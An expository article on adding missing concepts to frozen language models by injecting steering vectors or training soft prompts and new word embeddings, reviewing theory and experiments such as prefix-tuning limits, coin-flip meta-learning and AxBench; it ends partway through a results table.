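# Adding missing concepts to a language model by injecting features or training soft prompts

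## What it means for a model to lack a concept, and two ways to supply one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those predictions, and the model learns concepts in the process. It can write about sarcasm or compound interest because its training text contained many examples of both. Sometimes people want a model to use a concept that it never learned, or one that it learned but rarely uses. Further training can supply the concept, but it risks changing the model for every other use too. Researchers have therefore tried two ways to supply concepts while keeping the weights frozen. One is to add a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it runs. The other is to train a new input vector, which is in effect a new word.

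Either method can change what a model writes, but it is much harder to tell whether the model has acquired the concept that a definition or set of examples specifies, or only something that gives similar results on the test.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for trying. Their explicit premise is that people and machines conceptualize the world differently. Each has some concepts the other lacks, and they expect even the concepts that seem shared to differ on close inspection. Their example of a machine concept is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and if a general idea lay behind it, nobody has yet worked out what it was. There is firmer evidence from chess. Schut and colleagues (2023), whose work they cite,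 extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so at least some machine concepts are unfamiliar to people but learnable.

On this view, understanding a model and controlling it are both problems of communication. When people repeatedly need to refer to something new, they coin a word for it. A good word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, and it combines with the rest of the language. An English speaker can adopt the Dutch word *gezelligheid* (warmth and cosiness in company) or describe the idea in a sentence every time.

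Hewitt and colleagues partly grant the objection that a sentence describing a concept is good enough. They accept that a description may exist for any concept, but say it may be long, and long descriptions are hard to combine. (Nobody could form "courthouse" without "house".) This concession matters more than they acknowledge, because if a paragraph of English would do the job, the model already had the parts of the concept and lacked only a short way to refer to them. To the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway, they reply that superhuman systems will widen the gap. A superhuman system may well have concepts that people lack, but it does not follow that it will lack human concepts, which are usually the ones people want to add.

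### How a model holds a concept

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's vector in a table called the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The network receives only these input vectors, not the spelling. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model common in early experiments, each vector has 1,600 numbers.

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process as a running sum. If h_l is the vector that enters layer l at one token's position, then

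h_(l+1) = h_l + (output of attention in layer l) + (output of the feed-forward part of layer l).

Attention moves information between token positions, while the feed-forward part works on each position separately. The residual stream is the running sum of a token's input vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Its value at a given layer is the token's activation there. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the sum into a score for every item in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. Since each layer only adds to the stream, anything in it, including a vector added by an experimenter, stays there until a later layer cancels it.

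The usual explanation for why adding a vector would add a concept is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized. According to this hypothesis, networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If sentiment has the direction d₁ and formality d₂, the activation for a cheerful, formal sentence contains something like 3d₁ + 2d₂, and a larger multiple means more of the feature. The classic illustration uses word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

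There are reasons to expect such structure. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows in a simplified mathematical model that next-token prediction and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, together lead models to represent concepts linearly. But there is an unexplained mismatch between the proofs and experiments. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proofs cover only the last layer, whereas experiments find the clearest linear structure and the most effective interventions in the middle layers.

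The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are directions, has counterexamples, since some models represent the days of the week around a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly unfalsifiable because a defender can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the hypothesis doesn't cover. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. Anyone who injects a direction for a concept therefore assumes that the concept is roughly linear in that model and at that layer. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in one Llama 2 model and concluded that steering becomes unreliable where this assumption fails.

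Braun compared directions using cosine similarity, the standard measure. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (|u||v|), so it ignores length and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). When the examples he used to build a steering vector pointed in similar directions, the vector steered more reliably. A cosine near 0 is not very informative, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

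That same geometry lets a network store more features than it has dimensions, by giving them nearly perpendicular directions and tolerating some interference. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. Because of it, researchers cannot read the concepts off one coordinate at a time, so they train a separate small network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to undo the mixture. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any given token. Each direction d is an SAE feature. The best-known one is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Templeton and colleagues (2024) found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When they turned it up, the model's answers drifted to the bridge. People usually name a feature from the texts on which it is active, so the name is an interpretation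 and can be wrong.

### Three senses of "missing"

A model can lack a word for a concept and still represent the concept. For example, Korean speakers coined *gapbunssa* for a sudden awkward silence, taking one syllable from each of three words. A model that has never seen this word has surely seen descriptions of awkward silences. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) collected 4,271 Korean coinages and dated each one against the training cutoffs of 21 models. Given only the word, the commercial models defined 11.1 percent of the coinages newer than their training data. Given one sentence that used the word, they defined 31.2 percent. The weights were the same both times, so for many of these words the models could construct the meaning and lacked only its link to the word. It is unclear why the other two thirds stayed undefined. The sentence may have contained too little information, or the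 models may have lacked the concept too. A missing word can hurt performance whether or not the concept is also missing. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues (2024) that replacing one word with a nearly synonymous new coinage almost halves machine translation performance on average.

The model represents other concepts and has names for them, but does not use them unless something prompts it to. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, answered questions in 42.9 sentences on average, while the target answers averaged 1.2. The long answers don't show that Gemma lacks the concept of a single sentence. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and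 colleagues (2023) suspect that language models have a lot of this unused ability, which they call an "elicitation overhang".

The remaining case is a concept that the model does not represent at all. Sastre and Rosá (2026) invented one in *Concept Tokens*, a fictional building called the Austral Tower that they set beside the Eiffel Tower. No training text can have described it, but the concept is only partly missing, because the model already represents towers in general and most descriptions of the new one would combine familiar properties in a new way. Turner and colleagues imagine a borderline case, in which a model has been trained on text by eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians but never by an eloquent mathematician. It is unclear whether such a model lacks the concept of eloquent mathematics or just doesn't tend to write that way.

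What a successful intervention shows depends on what the model lacked. If a vector makes Gemma answer in one sentence, even a clean result shows only that the vector can trigger something the model could already do. If a vector stands in for *gapbunssa*, it supplies a name for a concept the model already represents. The vector has to add new content only when the model does not represent the concept, and only then does success show that a frozen model can acquire something. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) draws the same distinction for fine-tuning, between surfacing a latent capability and imparting a new one, and treats it as essential for judging what models can do and how safe they are.

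It is hard to show that a model does not represent something. Lee and colleagues define linear representation for a given model, layer, feature and set of texts. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and offset b make Wh(x) + b predict the feature's true value y(x) with an average error of at most ε, where h(x) is the activation on text x. Failing this test shows only that one kind of readout failed at one layer. The model *uses* a linear representation only if changing it changes the output in the corresponding way.

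Their survey gives the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear readouts for "black piece" and "white piece" were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, while readouts for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent. The model represented the board in terms that the researchers had not thought to try. Models can also learn which person runs which company even when researchers can find no linear map from one to the other. For most real concepts, "not represented" is therefore a conjecture, which is why invented concepts like the Austral Tower are useful.

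### Where the two interventions act

Injection acts partway up the network. At a chosen layer the experimenter replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Here v is the steering vector and α the strength. Turner and colleagues computed v from the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate"; there are other ways to find a direction. After they added a vector for weddings, GPT-2-XL continued the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" with talk of a wedding episode.

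Part of the effect comes directly through the final matrix, which is linear, so (ignoring a normalization step) v raises each word's score in proportion to α and to how well v lines up with that word's output vector. The rest comes from the later layers, which process the altered stream, usefully or not. A change in output therefore shows that the rest of the network reacts to v, but not that the model ordinarily uses v to represent the concept.

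Training an input vector acts at the very bottom. The experimenter adds a vector e that belongs to no existing word, shows the model texts that exhibit the concept, and measures a loss, a number that is high when the model finds those texts unlikely. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change with each number in e, moves e a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Nothing else moves:

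minimize over e: the average of L(x, y; e, θ), with the weights θ fixed,

where x is a prompt that contains the new vector and y the desired response. A soft prompt in the usual sense is one or more such vectors in front of every input. A neologism is a vector with its own vocabulary entry, which a user can put inside an ordinary sentence ("Give me a ___ answer"). If the new word is not in the prompt, the model behaves exactly as before, a guarantee that Hewitt and colleagues stress in their argument for new words. Injection has the same property at α = 0.

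A trained input vector has its own position in the sequence and affects other tokens only through attention. It passes through every layer, so the early layers can interpret it in the context of the surrounding sentence. An injected vector directly changes the activations of existing tokens after the early layers, so those layers can't interpret it in context.

### A better score without the concept

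A higher test score may not mean that the model has acquired the concept, as Sastre and Rosá's results show. They trained an input vector for a new token on 20 paragraphs about hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent falsehoods, with the token replacing the word throughout. Then they gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 factual questions and told it not to generate the token. Hallucinated answers fell from 28.7 to 21.9 percent, but correct answers also fell, from 25.1 to 17.6 percent, because the model declined to answer more often. Among the answers it did attempt, the share of correct ones fell from 46.7 to 44.6 percent. Telling the model to generate the token raised hallucinations to 31.2 percent, as expected, but it also raised refusals from 46.2 to 52.3 percent, which is odd if the model took the instruction as a request to make things up.

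They also compared the token with the full text of the definitions in the prompt. The totals were nearly the same, with 21.9 against 21.6 percent of answers hallucinated and 17.6 against 17.5 percent correct. But agreement on individual questions was low, with a Cohen's κ of 0.35, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that matching totals can't prove that the token and the definitions mean the same thing to the model. The low agreement doesn't prove that they mean different things, though, because small changes in a prompt can flip answers like these.

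The scores often come from an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers against written criteria. Researchers use judges because no formula detects flattery or hallucination. Judges are decent but imperfect. Sastre and Rosá's judge agreed with human labels at κ = 0.88 on 100 answers, and the Korean study's judge agreed with a human rater 81 percent of the time, at κ = 0.72. Even a perfect judge grades only the output, so any vector that produces text that looks right would score well.

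How much this matters depends on the goal. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for new words, count a word as successful if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as control over the output. The hallucination token arguably meets this standard. Testing whether it carries the original concept requires closer comparisons. First, one can check whether the model with the added vector does what the definition, the examples or a plain instruction calls for. Second, one can test whether the effect holds in settings unlike those that produced the vector. Third, one can ask the model to describe the vector in its own words and check whether replacing the vector with that description has the same effect. Fourth, one can check whether the vector activates the same internal features, for instance in an SAE, as the original concept does when it appears in ordinary text.

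## What theory says a frozen model can be made to do

An added vector can only work through computations that the frozen weights already perform. The weights determine how severe this limit is. Researchers can design a network in which one vector selects any behaviour, and they can prove that in some other networks no number of trained vectors will fit two simple examples. A model trained on ordinary text lies somewhere in between, but nobody has proved where.

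### What a trained vector does to an attention head

Each attention layer, the only route from a trained input vector to the other tokens, consists of several heads working in parallel. At token i, a head computes a score s_ij for every token j it can see and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir).

An attention head's output at token i is the weighted average t_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j, where x_j is the activation of token j and the matrix W_V determines what the head passes on from it.

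Now put a trained vector p in front of the text. The scores between the content tokens stay as they were, because they depend only on those tokens and on frozen weights. The denominator gains one term for the prefix. If token i now gives the prefix a weight of λ_i, all its other weights shrink by the factor 1 − λ_i, and the output becomes

t_i′ = (1 − λ_i) t_i + λ_i W_V p.

Suppose exp(s) is 6 for one content token and 4 for another, giving them attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Adding a prefix with exp(s) = 10 raises the total to 20, so the prefix gets a weight of 0.5. The content tokens' weights drop to 0.3 and 0.2, which is still a ratio of 3 to 2. If the content tokens have values of 10 and 20, the head's output without the prefix is 14. With a prefix whose value is 2, the output is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.

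Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) give this derivation in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and conclude that a prefix cannot change how a head distributes its attention across the content. It can only push the head's output towards a fixed vector, W_V p. The text affects the strength of the push, through λ_i, but not its direction. With several prefix vectors, the push can vary within the space they span. In the models examined, however, attention was divided among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way for every input, so the extra vectors added less than their number suggests.

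They proved this for prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors at the front of every layer, not just the input. Such a prefix can reproduce the effect of any soft prompt, and a soft prompt can reproduce that of any ordinary prompt, so the limit applies to all three. The ranking also shows up in experiments. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, performance dropped significantly when Li and Liang trained only the input vectors.

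### Eliciting and combining skills

Petrov and colleagues illustrated the limit using a transformer with one layer and one head, which they trained to sort ten digits into ascending order. It got 91 percent of sequences entirely right. When they retrained all the weights to sort in descending order, it got 85 percent right, but when they trained only a one-vector prefix for that task, it got none right. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and a prefix cannot reverse that.

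A second model had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) without any signal for which one to perform, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A single prefix vector was enough to raise its accuracy on any one of them to at least 90 percent. The researchers think the attention layer computes all four answers in parallel and the prefix selects one.

The most informative experiment used a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks. A prefix of 12 vectors brought it to 93 percent accuracy on sorting and then adding one, a combination absent from its training. The same kind of prefix reached 1 percent on counting how often each digit occurs. Counting isn't especially hard for a transformer, since LoRA, a method that trains a small correction to the weights, reached 92 percent on it in a smaller, four-layer model. A prefix with the same number of trainable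 parameters scored 0 in that model.

In these toy models, prefixes elicit skills and combine some of them but do not add a missing one. It is much less certain that this holds for large language models. The proof assumes that the activations entering the attention head are the same with and without the prefix, which is true only in the first layer. Petrov and colleagues analyze the second layer of a simplified network and find that the prefix does change its attention scores. But each new term depends on the content of only one of the two tokens involved, so the prefix cannot change how the head matches one token with another. They leave open whether trained vectors are more powerful when they come after the text, where their activations in deeper layers depend on the words before them. The question is also open for a neologism in the middle of a sentence. An early abstract of *When Do Prompting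 and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called soft prompts "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but in the 2024 version "strictly" was changed to "potentially".

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that prefixes do change attention patterns in real models. They took the final-layer attention weights of two prefix-tuned language models, removed the prefix's share, rescaled the rest and found patterns clearly different from those without the prefix. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows such changes after the first layer, but it shows that the one-head result alone can't explain how a deep model behaves. The evidence is thin, since the patterns come from one example per dataset. They also report that a 32-vector prefix altered the activations in layer 18 of a Qwen model far more than LoRA did (similarity to the original of 0.82 against 0.998, where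 1 means no change). They treat this as an approximate measure of changed attention, but it is a poor one, because λW_V p changes the activations even when the attention ratios between content tokens stay fixed.

The altered attention did not make their prefixes work well. After training on one example per category, Llama 2 7B classified 61.3 percent of encyclopedia abstracts correctly with a prefix and 90.1 percent with LoRA. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the prefix's poor performance to λ, because a large value makes the prefix overwhelm the text and a small value gives the prefix little effect.

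### The parallel argument for injection

Later layers read the residual stream by multiplying it by their weight matrices. For any such matrix W,

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv.

If Wv = 0, adding αv to the input of W does not change its output, however large α is. If this were true of every later matrix, adding αv would not change the model's output.

Adding a vector that no layer reads may still change the output, because most transformers rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, and the vector takes up part of that length. Take h = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and let v be the unit vector along the third coordinate, which nothing reads. Rescaling h to length 1 gives readable coordinates of 0.6 and 0.8. If we first add αv with α = 12, the length before rescaling is 13, and the readable coordinates shrink to about 0.23 and 0.31. Their ratio is the same, just as it was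 for the attention weights, but everything the later layers can read is smaller.

Completely unread directions are probably rare. The first matrix in the feed-forward part usually has several times as many rows as the stream has dimensions, so it will respond at least a little to almost any direction. The realistic form of the argument is that v works entirely through Wv, that is, through whatever the later layers learned to detect in training. A vector for a concept that the model does not represent would activate some mixture of existing detectors. The algebra doesn't rule out finding a v whose mixture produces the right behaviour.

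Injection also has a freedom that a prefix lacks. In the next attention layer, the score between tokens i and j has the form h_i·Mh_j, where M is a frozen matrix. If the experimenter adds αv at every position, the score becomes

h_i·Mh_j + αv·Mh_j + (terms that are the same for every j).

If we ignore normalization, the last terms cancel when the head turns scores into weights, but the middle one does not. Injection can therefore immediately change which tokens a head attends to. But it adds the same amount to token j's score no matter which token is attending to it. For example, it could make every token attend more to numbers, but it could not make each verb attend to its own subject if the head didn't already do something similar.

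### Networks that a prompt can program, and ones it cannot

The results so far suggest that trained vectors are weak. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove that for some networks they are as strong as anyone could wish. Pick any desired accuracy. There is a transformer with fixed weights such that, for every function in a very broad class, some soft prompt makes it compute that function to within that accuracy. (The class is all functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.)

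Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove the result by rounding all inputs and outputs to a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. They number these functions and build a transformer that already contains all of them before it receives a prompt. The transformer reads the number from the prompt and carries out the corresponding function.

In a construction by Petrov and colleagues, the vector itself holds the content. Their network takes one input token and gives one output token, and its single trained vector is a table of answers, one for each possible input token. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the vector (2/3, 3/3, 1/3) means that token 1 gets the answer 2, token 2 gets 3 and token 3 gets 1. The vector can specify any of the 27 possible tables, whereas an ordinary token in the same position can select at most three. The vector therefore supplies something new to the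 frozen network. But Petrov and colleagues built the network to look up answers in a vector, and training on text doesn't require a model to learn this. They also point out that someone who already had the whole table would not need a learning algorithm.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues get the opposite result by constructing two examples that no soft prompt of any length can make a given one-layer transformer reproduce. The inputs are [x₁, x₀] and [x₂, x₀], which share the same last token, and the prompt has to produce a different specified output at x₀ for each. By the formula above, the attention output at x₀ is a positive multiple of the original output plus a positive multiple of a vector c contributed by the prompt. Because c depends only on the prompt and x₀, it is the same vector in both examples. They choose x₁ and x₂ so that the original attention outputs o₁ and o₂ are at right angles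 to each other and to everything the targets require. The first example then requires c to point partly against o₁ to cancel it, while the second requires c to have no component along o₁, so no single c can satisfy both.

They confirmed this in an experiment with ten-dimensional tokens. Beyond a certain length, adding more prompt vectors no longer reduced the error, while LoRA fitted both examples almost perfectly. The theorem covers only a single layer and requires several technical conditions, such as full-rank attention matrices. It also requires exact output vectors, whereas a language model only has to give the right word the highest score, which is easier. For deeper networks, they prove that if every layer is limited enough in its effect that the network never maps two different inputs to the same output, no prompt can make it do so. Very large prompt vectors can break this condition.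 In LLaMA 7B, the soft prompt vectors did grow in size throughout training until the loss levelled off, which may be one reason why trained vectors are so unlike the vectors of ordinary words.

### One coin and two coins

These theorems all concern whether some vector exists. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) studied how close a trained prefix comes to the best possible performance, using a task simple enough that this optimum can be calculated. They trained a small transformer and a small LSTM (an older network that reads a sequence step by step) to predict coin flips. Each training sequence had 100 flips of a new coin, with its probability of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, the best estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's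 rule.

A network that follows this rule behaves as if it kept an estimate of the coin's bias and updated it with each flip. Flips placed in front of the sequence count as more evidence. To specialize the network to a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time, the prefix would have to fix that estimate at 0.2. Six ordinary flips can't do that. The rule gives 2/8 = 0.25 if one of them is heads and 1/8 = 0.125 if none are, and either way the estimate keeps changing as new flips arrive. Six trained vectors did reach optimal performance in both networks, and performance was only slightly worse on sequences four times as long as those in the tuning data. The vectors can evidently put the network in a state that no six flips would produce.

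The second target was a mixture of two coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.2 and 0.8. Each sequence came from one of the coins, and the network had to infer which. After seven heads and five tails, the ideal predictor assigns a 94 percent probability to the 0.8 coin and a probability of 0.76 to heads on the next flip. Laplace's rule gives 8/14, or 0.57. Soft prompts of either six or 25 vectors improved the transformer's predictions but did not make them optimal, whereas training the weights did.

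Genewein and colleagues explain this by the shape of the model's belief about the coin's bias. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the belief has one peak after any sequence of flips. More flips move the peak and narrow it, but cannot split it into one peak at 0.2 and another at 0.8. This argument strictly covers only prefixes made of ordinary flips, since a trained vector is not evidence about any coin. Experiments found that soft prompts hit the same limit.

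The networks had trained on coins like both of these, so no component was missing. Petrov and colleagues showed that a prefix can chain sorting with adding one, but here a prefix could not restrict a network to exactly two familiar options. Whether a model can reach a new combination of familiar parts seems to depend on how the parts combine. The result also counts against Petrov and colleagues' suggestion that if prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills for it.

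One result from Genewein and colleagues fits neither account well. They trained soft prompts for untrained networks with random weights. The prompts had little effect on the LSTM, but they brought the transformer close to optimal both on the two-coin mixture and on coins of every kind. They can hardly have elicited a skill learned in training. Perhaps the task is very easy for a transformer, because it requires little more than the share of heads so far, and attention computes averages even with random weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a much weaker effect on classification tasks, where prefix-tuning a randomly initialized GPT-2 barely beat always choosing the most common label.

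The random transformer's performance also fell off rapidly once sequences exceeded 50 flips, the length used for tuning. This is a very clear case of a vector that imitates a target on the test, and the scores up to 50 flips would not have revealed the imitation.

### Reciting a text

A single vector can hold a lot of information. When Petrov and colleagues fed LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it produced 24,426 different continuations. By varying one trained vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively. Kuratov and colleagues (2025) trained single vectors that make a frozen model reproduce long texts. However, Wang, Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Meyer and colleagues that there is an upper limit on how much new information a model can take in through its prompt.

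A vector that makes a frozen model reproduce a definition may not give it the concept, because training the vector rewards only producing the right tokens in the right order. Petrov and colleagues prove that, for a suitably built transformer, every possible sequence of tokens has a vector that makes the model produce it, and most of those sequences are gibberish. A model can recite a passage without being able to draw a conclusion from it. A model that had the concept could use it in sentences that are not in the passage, which is why tests with an invented building ask about more than its description.

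Recitation could still help indirectly. Once the model has written out a definition, the words are in its context and it can use them like any other prompt. The vector would then only retrieve the definition, and any understanding would come from the model reading it.

### Steering as a change of prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a network with beliefs to injection. In this account, examples in the prompt act as evidence for a concept, and a steering vector changes the model's prior, the probability it assigns to the concept before any evidence.

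The derivation starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose the activation contains the concept's direction d with strength β, and that the model's log odds for the concept, log(p/(1 − p)), are a linear function aβ + b. Adding αd to the activation raises them to aβ + aα + b. The extra aα is the same for every input, which is exactly what a change in the prior odds would do. For N examples in the prompt, Bigelow and colleagues add a term that grows more slowly than N, based on earlier measurements:

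log odds = b + aα + γN^k, with k below 1.

Equal steps in α therefore have very unequal effects on behaviour. If the log odds start at −4, the probability is 2 percent, and three successive steps of +2 raise it to 12, 50 and 88 percent. Steering and examples can also replace each other. With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, and a model steered by +2 needs four.

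They tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five personas including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The model answered yes or no to whether it would say a given statement, after seeing up to 128 examples of a persona's answers and with steering vectors applied at various strengths. They fitted the formula's four constants on some strengths and predicted the model's average behaviour at others, and the predictions correlated with the results at 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it took for the model to answer mostly as the persona would, with a correlation of 0.97.

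The close fit supports the claim that steering and examples add up on the log-odds scale. It is weaker evidence about belief, because many mechanisms could produce S-shaped curves that shift sideways. The formula also describes averages better than individual answers, and it fails at large steering strengths, where the altered activations no longer resemble any that the model produces itself.

Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose concepts to which the model assigns a low probability but which it can follow accurately. Every persona in the test was therefore missing only in the sense that the model did not use it by default. Under the formula, a concept that the model does not represent has a prior probability of zero, which corresponds to log odds of minus infinity, so no finite amount of steering would change the model's belief in it. Bigelow and colleagues draw the same conclusion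 but didn't test it. There is reason to be cautious about it, because trained vectors worked on the random transformer without any prior that training could have supplied.

If a steering vector has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, one of the models they tried. They suggest that the model may represent beliefs nonlinearly, that their method of building the vector may not suit the model, or that the model may not represent the behaviour distinctly enough, but they can't tell which.

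## Experiments that inject a direction into the activations

In most injection experiments, researchers derive the steering vector from the model's own activations. They subtract its activations on text without a concept from its activations on text that contains the concept, and inject the difference. This method can now steer a model towards hundreds of concepts, but only because the model's activations already change when each concept appears in its input.

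### Extracting a direction by difference of means

Suppose the concept is a fear of marriage. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and asked the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts began with an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. They recorded the model's activation at one token in each layer. Difference of means, the simplest of the five extraction methods they compared, then subtracts one average from the other:

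v = (average h with the instruction) − (average h without it).

They rescaled v to length 1 before injecting it.

Averaging is meant to remove everything except the concept. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, where the first coordinate tracks fear of marriage and the second tracks formality. Three prompts with the instruction give (4, 3), (6, 1) and (5, 2), which average to (5, 2). Three without it give (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 2), which average to (2, 2). The difference is (3, 0), which points only along the fear coordinate because average formality is the same in both groups. Now suppose the prompts with the instruction were also more formal, which adds 4 to each second coordinate. Their average becomes (5, 6), and the difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. This vector raises formality more than fear, and the error can't be detected from the calculation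 alone.

The experimenter also has to choose a token, a layer and a strength. Prompts for a chat model end with a few formatting tokens, including one marker that opens the header of the model's turn and another that closes it. When Davarmanesh and colleagues applied difference of means to Llama 3.1 8B, activations from the opening marker gave a success score of 72.5 percent for fears and 53.9 percent for moods. Activations from the closing marker gave 5.9 percent for fears and 97.1 percent for moods. A vector may therefore fail only because the experimenter took it from the wrong token.

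The effect also depends on the layer and the strength of the injection. Turner and colleagues injected their wedding vector at each layer of GPT-2-XL in turn. It worked even at the first layer and best around layer 6, where over 90 percent of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 percent normally. A wedding vector multiplied by 100 produced broken sentences about "my wedding".

### Directions from an SAE or from gradient descent

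An SAE provides directions without any paired prompts. Researchers can inject a feature's direction d as before, or they can clamp the feature, which means forcing its strength to a fixed value c. If its current strength is f, clamping amounts to

h′ = h + (c − f)d,

so it adds more at tokens where the feature is weak. With difference of means, the experimenter starts from a concept and gets a direction. With an SAE, the experimenter starts from a direction and has to work out which concept it stands for.

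The experimenter can instead find v by gradient descent, training it to raise the probability of example responses that show the concept. This is like training a soft prompt, except that the vector enters partway up the network. Training doesn't require v to resemble anything the model computes when it reads about the concept, so v's success in producing the right text is weaker evidence about what it means.

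### Activation addition on GPT-2-XL

In 2023, Turner and colleagues made a vector from a single pair of prompts. For weddings, they subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings" and added the result to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. Researchers now average over many prompts and use much stronger models. But it is still worth asking, as Turner and colleagues did, whether injecting a vector is just a roundabout way of inserting a word.

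The researchers tested this with anger. A vector for "Anger" minus "Calm", injected at layer 20, made the model's completions abusive. When they instead injected the difference between the two words' input vectors at layer 20, the completions were barely angrier, if at all. The difference taken from activations just before layer 2 had a clearer but erratic effect. The researchers concluded that the raw word vectors are not enough and that most of the effect comes from the processing in the layers in between. However, activations in the earliest layers are also much shorter vectors, so the weaker effect may be partly due to injecting a smaller vector.

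A second test compared the wedding vector with the word "weddings" placed in front of each sentence. On sentences about weddings, the vector lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, to 0.875 times its normal value, and the word lowered it to 0.890. On unrelated sentences, the vector left perplexity nearly unchanged, at 0.994 times its normal value, while the word raised it to 1.132. Injecting the vector therefore did not have the same effect as putting the word in front of the sentence. But the vector came from the model's activations on the word "weddings", so the experiment injected the processed form of a word the model already knew.

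Some attempts failed. Adding a direction for "Love" had no effect unless the researchers also subtracted one for "Hate". When they tried to inject a made-up rule, that the model should follow the word "goose" with a scream, the model produced incoherent text with no sign of the rule. They doubt that activation engineering can teach a model a new skill.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared injection with prompting and fine-tuning in *AxBench*, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with automatically written labels. Every concept was therefore the label of a feature found in the model family under test, which ought to favour SAEs. It also means that, if the labels are right, the benchmark contains no concept that the model fails to represent.

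For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model itself wrote 72 without it by answering ordinary instructions. This may be an example of the formality problem in the toy example, because a difference of means would also pick up the difference between GPT-4o-mini's style and Gemma's. A classifier that only counts words could tell the two kinds of response apart very well, and Wu and colleagues say the classifier exploits statistical biases in machine-written text.

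To test steering, they gave the model ten instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. Five instructions served to choose the strength and the other five to evaluate it. An LLM judge gave every response three scores of 0, 1 or 2: one for how well it included the concept, one for how well it followed the instruction and one for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

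which is 0 if any of the three is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects texts that contain the concept. Their score is the probability that the method gives a random text with the concept a higher value than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

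| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to the activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
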